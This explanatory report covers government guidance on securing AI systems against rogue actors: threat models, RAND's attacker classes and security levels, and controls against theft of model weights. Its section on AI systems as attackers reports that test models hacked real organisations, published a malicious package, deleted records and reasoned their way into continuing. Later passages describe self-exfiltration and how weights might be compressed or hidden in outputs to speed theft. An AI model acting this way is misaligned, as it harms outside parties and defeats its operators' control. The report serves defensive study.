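# Keeping AI systems away from rogue actors: the threats behind government security guidance

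## What the guidance is and what a threat model contains

Since 2023, governments have published a growing body of guidance on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from people who would steal, alter or abuse them. An important early example was *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023 with the endorsement of agencies from 18 countries. In a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2023), a senior American official described it as the first detailed international agreement on how to keep AI safe from "rogue actors". The guidelines use the terms "attackers" and "adversaries" instead, but "rogue actors" is a convenient term for anyone who uses, alters or takes an AI system with harmful intent or without permission.

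Security guidance depends on a threat model, a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, against which routes of attack, and what harm a successful attack would cause. Agencies with different threat models have written guidance on "AI security" that has little in common.

### The guidelines of November 2023

The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work. It wrote the text with CISA, 21 other agencies and ministries, and industry experts, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. CISA (2023) announced the guidance on Sunday 26 November and the NCSC announced it the next day, so both dates are in use. The signatories include every G7 member and countries such as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the companies with the most to lose from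 a stolen model, all contributed.

The guidelines were timed to follow the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted at the start of that month. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post for the NCSC's blog, Claire W presents them as a continuation of the summit's call for AI that is "secure by design". Under that principle, manufacturers build security in from the start and take responsibility for it, instead of leaving customers to add it afterwards.

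The guidance is mainly for providers, organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name. Most providers build a product on a model that another company runs rather than training their own, and the agencies had these firms particularly in mind. The agencies reason that a user far down the supply chain can seldom see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the provider of each component should be responsible for the security of the people who depend on it.

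The recommendations follow the life cycle of a system through four stages:

- Secure design covers staff training, the modelling of threats, and the choice of a model.
- Secure development covers the vetting of suppliers, an inventory of valuable assets, and records of the data, models and prompts in use.
- Secure deployment covers protection of the model and its infrastructure, plans for incidents, and security testing before release.
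- Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring of what goes into and comes out of the system, safe updates, and the sharing of lessons with others.

The guidance describes nearly all of this as the practice of a well-run organisation ("You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management of any models"), so readers can measure their own practice against it. The agreement is non-binding, its recommendations are mostly general, and the agencies offer the text "as is" and disclaim liability for its use. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, made a modest and fair claim for the agreement, telling Reuters that its value lay in so many countries affirming that security must come first at the design phase.

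### Models, weights, APIs and agents

Four technical terms recur throughout the guidance. A model is the core of an AI system. It is software that has learned patterns from data, so programmers don't have to write out every rule. The large language models behind chatbots take in text and reply with text.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain what the model has learned. A developer can store and copy them as ordinary computer files. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, singles out the weights as a particularly critical component because they embody all the computing power, data and research that went into the training.

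Most customers do not have access to the weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), which passes text to a model on the developer's computers and returns the answer. The developer can therefore monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close an account.

Besides answering questions, an AI agent uses tools to take actions, such as sending mail, running code or changing files. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. Johnson (2026) points out in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that "super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's preferred term for AI.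 In American documents from late 2026, "SI system" usually means "AI system".

### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model has five parts. The asset is the thing worth protecting. The attacker is a person or group with some aim and some means. The route is the way in. The harm is what follows if the attack succeeds, and to whom. The safeguard is whatever blocks the route or limits the harm. (In writing about AI models, "safeguards" usually has a narrower sense: measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring.)

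Suppose that a hospital puts a chatbot on its patient website. The hospital rents the underlying model from a software company through an API. It has given the chatbot access to patient records and to a set of leaflets on medicines, and permission to move appointments, which makes the chatbot a simple agent. Three of the threats that the hospital might write down are these:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
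|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Patient records | Leaflets from which the chatbot takes its answers | The booking service |
| Attacker | A blackmailer | A contractor with a grudge | A gang that lives by extortion |
| Route | Logs in with a stolen password and coaxes the chatbot into fetching other patients' files | Changes a dose in one leaflet | Floods the chatbot with automated requests |
| Harm | Diagnoses reach a criminal, and the hospital faces legal claims | A patient takes too much of a drug | Patients cannot rebook, and the hospital's bill for the API soars |
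| Safeguard | The records system releases only the logged-in patient's file, whatever the chatbot requests | A second employee must approve every change | A cap on requests per account, and a telephone line with staff |

The column headings are the three classic goals of information security. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means data and software stay as their owner intended, so that people can rely on the results. Availability means authorised users can access the system when they need it. The opening summary of the 2023 guidelines puts these goals more plainly, saying that systems should function as intended, be available when needed, and work without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties. The NSA's 2024 guidance gives the three goals as its first aim, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's cyber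 agency, NCSC-NZ, lists them as what an attacker might compromise through a supplier.

Only the blackmailer in this example uses an attack specific to AI. The contractor needs a password and a text editor, and the gang's flood would work against any website. This fits the agencies' view that AI systems face new kinds of vulnerability on top of the ordinary ones. Exploiting the new kinds is called adversarial machine learning, and the guidelines' examples include prompt injection (placing text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction) and data poisoning (planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves). But the best defense against the blackmailer is an ordinary access rule in the records system, because it holds even if the trick works completely on the chatbot.

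A change to one part of the threat model changes the rest. If the hospital had downloaded a model and trained it further on its own letters, the weights would be on its own servers and would join the list of assets. If the attacker were a foreign intelligence service, the second employee's approval might do little to stop it. The 2023 guidelines warn that methods and sophistication vary with the adversary, and they give no fixed template. An organisation should consider how the system, its users, other organisations and wider society would be affected if an AI component failed or fell into the wrong hands, and should document its decisions.

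Later documents are more exact about some of the parts. If an organisation runs another company's model on its own premises or in a private cloud, the NSA and its partners advise it to require a threat model from the developer and to plan its defences around that threat model. A draft NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) describes an attacker by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge matters a good deal in the hospital's case because the contractor knows which leaflet the chatbot consults, while an outsider would have to guess.

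### Two meanings of misuse

In all three columns of the table, somebody attacks the chatbot, and the harm falls on the hospital or its patients. But a fraudster could instead open an ordinary account with the company that supplies the model and use the model to write persuasive letters to pensioners about a fake investment. No records would leak, nobody would have altered the model, and the service would run without interruption. A test for confidentiality, integrity and availability might find nothing wrong, because the victims have no connection to the system.

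People use "misuse" to mean both attacks on an AI system, which harm its owner and users, and harmful use of an AI system, which harms third parties. This causes a lot of confusion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes a case of harmful use in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords, and broke into some of them with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. The campaign harmed the owners of the devices.

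Cybersecurity agencies write mostly about attacks on AI systems. The 2023 guidelines list three unwanted effects: damage to a model's performance, users taking actions without permission, and the extraction of sensitive information about the model. The guidelines mention harmful use briefly. For example, the deployment section in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's web edition (2023) has a sentence about controls against using the system "in malicious ways". Reuters noted at the time that the agreement did not address questions about the appropriate uses of AI.

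NIST's guidance on misuse aims to protect the public from harm done with a model, rather than to protect the model itself. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025, draft NIST AI 800-1), the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The scenarios are weapons development, cyberattacks and abusive sexual imagery. The institute's version of a threat model, the "threat profile", consists of a malicious task, an actor, a way of using the model for the task, and the mechanism by which harm would follow. It does not include an asset.

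Jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals, looks like both an attack on the system and a harmful use of it. The institute classifies such cases by what permission the person had. Breaking into a system one has no access to counts as unauthorised access. Using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose, as in jailbreaking, counts as unauthorised use.

All this guidance is voluntary, so organizations probably follow it more closely when it protects them than when it mainly protects others. A hospital has reason to guard its records because doing so protects it from lawsuits, but a developer that screens its customers for fraudsters spends its own money largely for the benefit of strangers.

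Stealing a model's weights is both an attack on the owner, who loses an expensive asset, and a way to misuse the model, because the thief can run it against anybody without the developer monitoring its use. For this reason, the NSA and its partners mention preventing theft and mitigating misuse together in their guidance on securing deployed systems, with weights as the example. The AI Safety Institute also includes protection from unauthorised access among the seven objectives in its misuse guidance.

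Cyber agencies have begun to address AI as an attacker's tool elsewhere too. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert to potential targets about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits that let AI agents carry out intrusions. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports CISA's assessment that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit.

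Some incidents involve no rogue actor. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models under test had got out of their test environments and hacked real organisations. NIST, the NSA and CISA published key practices in response that October. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. They describe the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If an outsider planted the instruction through prompt injection or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), the agencies count the action as instructed, so the case belongs with rogue-actor threats. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) draws a similar line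 between cyberattacks that target AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

### Later documents and their status

The main publications since the 2023 guidelines are these:

- 15 April 2024: *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems built by others. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the authors: the NSA, CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.
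- July 2024 and January 2025: the first and second public drafts of NIST AI 800-1, on harmful use of powerful models.
- 22 May 2025: *AI Data Security*, which NSA (2025) and partners wrote about the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems.
- March 2026: guidance on the AI supply chain from agencies of eight countries under Canadian leadership, according to OODA Loop's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning*.
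- 30 April 2026: *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, an Australian-led guide to the risks of agents that NSA (2026) joined.
- 8 September 2026: an advisory from the NSA, FBI and CISA on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. As MeriTalk reported, it accuses six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale.
- 16 October 2026: the ten key practices on incidents in which an agent exceeds its limits.
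- 9 November 2026: NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks, with a focus on agents. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December.

The agencies have mostly added to the older texts rather than rewriting them. The 2024 guidance expands on the deployment and operation stages of the 2023 guidelines, and CISA still lists both documents among its AI publications. The NCSC and CISA promised in 2023 to review the guidelines regularly, yet the Australian web edition lists 27 November 2023 as both its publication date and its last update. The guidelines are most dated on agents, where the advice is little more than to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger.

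NIST AI 800-1, NIST's main text on harmful use, is still a draft nearly two years after its release. The second draft replaced the first after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database that tracks regulation, still lists the status as "processing consultation".

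## Who counts as a rogue actor

Two separate tests decide whether someone is a rogue actor. A person is malicious if they intend harm, and unauthorised if they have no permission for what they are doing. Neither test settles the other, because people can do harm with permission and can trespass without meaning any harm. This gives four combinations:

| | Has permission | Has no permission |
|---|---|---|
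| Intends harm | A gang writes scam letters with a model that it downloaded under a licence allowing any use | A spy steals a developer's model weights to run cyberattacks |
| Intends no harm | A security researcher attacks a chatbot with its owner's consent | A hobbyist gets into an unreleased model to see what it can do |

Everyone in the table except the researcher is a rogue actor, since failing either test is enough. The researcher may send the chatbot the same hostile messages as a criminal, but has the owner's consent to do so. NCSC and CISA advise organisations to give that consent to people who look for vulnerabilities and report them.

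Permission here means permission for the act itself, so a valid password is not enough. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, uses the same rule, under which an employee who may see a secret but passes it to an outsider is acting without authorisation. By this standard, a fraudster with a paid account at an AI company fails both tests, because the company's terms forbid fraud. The gang in the table fails only one, because it runs the model on its own computers under a licence that permits anything, so no supplier can refuse.

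Government guidance seldom makes these distinctions. The 2023 guidelines never define "attacker", "adversary" or "unauthorised parties". NSA's website summary of the guidelines replaces "attackers" with "malicious cyber actors", which adds a claim about motive. The 2024 guidance on deployment, by NSA and its partners, uses "malicious actors" throughout. The closest it comes to a definition is a remark that such actors have historically stolen sensitive information and intellectual property to advance their interests, which describes spies better than hobbyists.

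This leaves it unclear whether a harmless trespasser counts, and how an operator should recognise malice. The 2024 guidance recommends a means of immediately blocking "users suspected of being malicious", but gives no standard for suspicion. Most technical defences enforce permission because it is much easier to check than motive, which an operator cannot see directly in a user's requests. Intent matters more when the operator decides what to do about a breach.

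The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more demanding. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to specify the threat actors that its security is meant to stop, including insiders.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Naming an attacker is of little use without some estimate of what the attacker can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which its researchers developed in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each class has an upper limit, described as a team with a certain budget and a certain amount of time:

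| Class | Team | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
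| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
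| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | The most capable states, for their few highest priorities |

The classes describe operations, so the same group can fall into different classes at different times. A skilled criminal gang is in OC1 when it sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets, and in OC3 when it spends months on one company. An intelligence agency's routine work falls in OC4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Each class includes the abilities of those below it, and RAND pairs each with a security level meant to stop it.

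Criminals range from OC1 to OC3, companies that spy on rivals are in OC3, and states are mostly in OC4 and OC5. A large company could spend far more than $1 million on an attack, but without state backing it would still lack the legal cover and the access to communications networks that distinguish OC4.

The budgets cover a single operation and leave out earlier investment, which makes states look easier to resist than they are. RAND points out that a state that has already developed a way into a widely used program can reuse it for much less than it cost to develop. The estimates for OC4 and OC5 attackers are also the least certain. RAND's experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, and national security specialists told the researchers that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

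### Insiders and borrowed capacity

An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or acts under coercion. One disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than ten professional hackers, but already has the access that the hackers would spend months trying to get. RAND still puts both in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer that has hardened its network against criminal gangs may therefore still be vulnerable to its own staff.

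Although RAND's experts disagreed about many routes of attack, they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The 2026 study reports stronger views from a workshop in May 2025, where 20 specialists consistently put human intelligence (spying through people) at the top of their concerns. Those concerns included employees who let something slip in casual conversation. Such an employee is not a rogue actor, though the listener may be. These are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. The workshop was also about ideas, which a person can memorise, whereas the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) take up terabytes and are harder to remove unnoticed.

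Insiders also matter because outsiders can hire them. RAND's definitions of OC1 to OC3 assume that an outside attacker starts with no access to the organisation, but a successful bribe can provide it. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the routes to a model's weights. Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, has found criminals recruiting staff in the financial sector, and has also found insiders offering their access for sale.

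Attackers can also buy tools. The Carnegie Endowment's 2019 study of threats to banks described online criminal marketplaces that sell tools and services. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device. Commercial AI services now also supply some of the skill, as in the GAO's case of the low-skilled attacker. RAND set its team sizes in 2024 and reprinted them unchanged in 2026. An AI agent may already do some of the work that those figures assume a person does. If so, a small team could operate above the class its size implies.

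The most valuable help comes from governments. A state can protect a gang from prosecution or pass it intercepted messages without employing any of its members. RAND adds that a developer will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. Defenders should therefore plan for the help an attacker could get as well as the resources it already has.

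### Hard cases

A customer might use an AI service for ordinary work for a year, then run into debt and start using it for fraud. That customer would pass both tests at first and later fail both, so "rogue actor" has to describe what someone is doing at a given time, not a type of person. No check at sign-up could catch this customer, and the account, name and credit card would stay the same after the fraud began. The 2023 guidelines contain two relevant measures: telling users which uses the provider prohibits, and logging what they send so that the provider can investigate misuse.

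Curious outsiders have gained access to a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day in April 2026 when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and had meant to limit it to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

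These people were unauthorised but, according to that account, not malicious. They should still count as rogue actors, because Anthropic could not have known their intentions in advance and people with worse intentions could have used the same opening. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random forum had got in, then "it's already been breached by China". That doesn't follow, because the case shows that Anthropic's restrictions had a gap but is no evidence about who else found it.

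An actor is unauthorised if it lacks the developer's permission, even if its own government tolerates what it does. Suppose a firm breaks an AI developer's terms of use to copy the abilities of the developer's model, and the firm's government probably knows and does nothing. The American advisory on distillation concerns copying of this kind. The firm wants a better product and may wish nobody harm, and it may not be breaking any law that its own courts would enforce. It is still unauthorised, because the developer has not agreed to the copying. The government's tolerance does affect the threat, since a firm with no fear of prosecution can persist after the developer has caught it.

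The employee who acts on conviction is the most sympathetic of these figures. An engineer might publish a model's weights in the belief that such a powerful technology should belong to everyone. Under the rule of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the engineer had no right to release them, even with good intentions. The motive does not limit the damage either, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. An engineer who reports a danger to a regulator is in a different position if the law protects that report, because an employer cannot withhold permission that the law grants. RAND's example of insiders, "disgruntled employees", describes neither engineer well, and a company that looks only for debts and grudges among its staff would probably overlook both.

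### The AI system as a possible attacker

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) called software "rogue", reporting that OpenAI's "rogue models" had hacked another company during testing. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth.

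Anthropic published an assessment of all four in September 2026. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret text. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the models ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. Four different models were involved:

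- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' automatic scanners. The model used a credential that leaked from one of them to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
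- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to third parties, and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it revised that view and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows them to continue, and for recklessness, which means being willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

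The best evidence for bias comes from an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between models or attempts at concealment in any of the incidents. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and its analysis of the fourth incident was preliminary. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four.

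The models acted without permission, since none of the outside organisations had agreed to an attack. Malice is harder to establish. The behaviour Anthropic found resembles what a court would call recklessness in a person, which is blameworthy but different from wanting to do harm. The definition of a rogue actor also fits badly, because it covers people who use, alter or take an AI system, whereas here the AI systems themselves broke into other organisations' computers.

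The definition fits much better if a model copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control, which specialists call self-exfiltration, because the asset and the loss are then the same as in any other theft of weights. According to ASIS, the EU code requires four measures against insider threats, including background checks on staff and keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, which the code supplements, gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the code demands extensive measures on misuse and cybersecurity.

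There is a good case for covering AI models and human attackers in one threat model. Much like a human insider, a model working inside a company has legitimate access to code and data and can exceed its instructions. Isolation, narrow permissions and monitoring restrain both. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An organisation that discovers an intruder must first shut it out, whether or not a person is in control.

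Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, disagrees, calling the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, talk of an attacker draws attention away from the people who left the connection open. Much of what deters or screens out human attackers is also useless here, because nobody can prosecute a model or check its references. But a developer can retrain it, and sometimes a reminder is enough to stop it. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a message restating which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. The figure fell to 40% when the message came three turns earlier.

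RAND's 2026 study takes a middle position, treating AI systems as a possible route of attack. For example, a company's internal coding assistant might reveal a secret project to an employee without clearance for it. American agencies distinguish the categories by using a separate term, "control incident".

The two sides agree on most of the barriers and differ mainly about causes and remedies. It makes sense to plan the barriers together and count self-exfiltration as theft of weights, but to record separately whether each incident came from a person or a model. A company that finds a thief has to learn who it was and how they got in. If its own model has attacked outsiders, it also has to change how it trains and tests the model, because better isolation alone would not change what the model does the next time a barrier fails.

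## Theft of model weights

A frontier model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, so an attacker who copies the weights gets the product of the developer's money, data and research without paying for it. RAND's 2024 report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

To use the weights, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture. Computing power is relatively cheap. RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections that a developer fixes before training. Many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. With the weights and architecture, the thief can run the model in any country that has enough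 suitable chips.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, just as nobody can recall weights that an employee publishes. The copy runs without any contact with the developer, and the thief can copy it again.

A thief who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs on the developer's computers, and account monitoring works only on traffic that the developer can see. The model's trained refusals are stored in the weights, but the thief can weaken them by training the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training because the knowledge is already in the model and only its way of answering has to change.

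The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights with open-weight models, but says the stolen ones may lack any mitigations. Unlike a thief, a company that publishes a model has a reputation, customers and legal duties to consider.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. They take up terabytes, and few jobs require reading the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and much training data comes from public sources. Weights are still difficult to protect, mainly because customers expect a model to be online all the time, so its developer cannot simply keep the weights offline.

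The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights. They included a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The routes fall into nine categories:

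- Running unauthorised code (4 routes), usually by exploiting flaws in software.
- Compromising existing credentials (4), such as passwords.
- Undermining the access control system itself (4), for example through a weakness in its encryption.
- Bypassing the primary security system altogether (3), for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights.
- AI-specific attacks (5), which include distillation.
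- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3), such as wiretaps and the interception of signals that equipment gives off.
- Unauthorised physical access (7), from planted devices to armed break-ins and military takeover.
- Supply chain attacks (3), through the developer's suppliers of equipment, software or services.
- Human intelligence (5), such as bribery and extortion.

Only five of the attack routes are specific to AI, and the largest category involves doors, guards and hardware. Some of the most common routes are also mundane. The breach of the password manager company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

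Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Strong encryption of the main copy will not protect the weights if a researcher has left a second copy on a poorly protected server, or if an administrator takes a bribe.

The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security, and counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every class up to OC3, which includes criminal gangs and insiders, but more than 1 for the state-level classes OC4 or OC5. A developer that worries only about criminals and its own staff can ignore those eight. Up to 30 others are at least somewhat feasible for attackers without state backing.

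Each score describes a single operation, so the risk from repeated attempts is higher than a low score suggests. If an attack has a 5% chance of success and attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The scores are also rough averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was highly uncertain, and they differed widely on routes outside ordinary cybersecurity, such as intercepting stray signals.

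### The five security levels

RAND used the scores to decide which measures belong at which security level. A measure against a given route enters at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that route. Each level includes everything below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access limits and logs, encryption on a best-effort basis |
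| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights on servers only and never on laptops, keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A few central copies, an interface that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing (which shields data inside protected hardware during use) |
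| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on who may supply hardware and software |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker will know of flaws that the defender doesn't. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for staff, because SL2 has no defence designed against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

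The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. As a compromise, RAND suggests a better interface that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. That seems right, since most researchers need to experiment on the weights, which rarely requires having a copy of them.

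### The NSA's controls, attacker by attacker

The April 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners contains several of the same measures. The agencies did not match each control to a class of attacker, but readers can do so using RAND's classes.

Two-person control means nobody can access the weights without a second authorised person's approval. It stops a lone insider, including one being blackmailed, and an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. Two insiders acting together can defeat it, and so can an attacker who bypasses the approval step through a flaw in the access control system.

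Isolated storage keeps the weights in a vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network. It is the best of these controls against a criminal gang that gets into the office network through a deceptive email and then moves from machine to machine, because the gang can't reach the weights from there. It does much less against an employee who works inside the restricted zone. An intelligence agency might also get into the zone by tampering with equipment before the developer installs it.

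The agencies advise operators to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a separate device built to protect keys. Anyone who steals only a disk or a backup, whether a burglar or a dishonest contractor in the data centre, then can't read the weights without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that server can read them from its memory, even if the key is stored separately.

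Minimal interfaces return only the data that a task requires. Customers get an answer without the extra technical detail that could help them reconstruct parts of the model. Inside the company, engineers can test the model but not download it, which stops an opportunistic insider or someone using that insider's account. Minimal interfaces don't stop an attacker who has taken over the machine the interface runs on.

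To protect against intelligence agencies, the guidance also recommends that operators disable unneeded communication hardware and guard against eavesdropping on the signals that machines emit, though only "as feasible". RAND doesn't recommend comparable measures until SL4. An organisation that adopted the whole list would be well protected against most criminals and lone employees. The biggest gap is that encryption doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the server while the model is running.

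### How long a theft takes

An intruder in that position still has to get the weights out, and their size helps the defender. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, each of which takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes, too short a time for most security teams to notice the transfer and stop it. Now suppose that hardware at the edge of the system lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day:

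1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 100 days

A cap on outbound data slows the theft of weights, giving other defences time to detect the intruder. If the defender has a 3% chance of discovering the intruder on any given day, the intruder has only about a 5% chance of lasting 100 days. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days.

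A cap is practical only if the legitimate output is much smaller than the weights. A 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, so a cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows two million of them, which is plenty for a research group. But a public chatbot that sends a billion answers a day puts out 5 terabytes, five times the size of the weights. The developer can divide the service into many separately capped clusters, but an intruder in several of them could take a different part of the weights from each. These numbers help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some called them an extremely useful tool that would hardly hinder legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to it.

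When a model must produce a lot of output, a thief may try to hide pieces of its weights in answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on the model's output that would leave less room for hidden data. The checks are meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and so move a developer from SL3 towards SL4.

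A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so it is useful only alongside physical controls, such as searches and a ban on personal devices.

### The draft SL5 standard and sealed hardware

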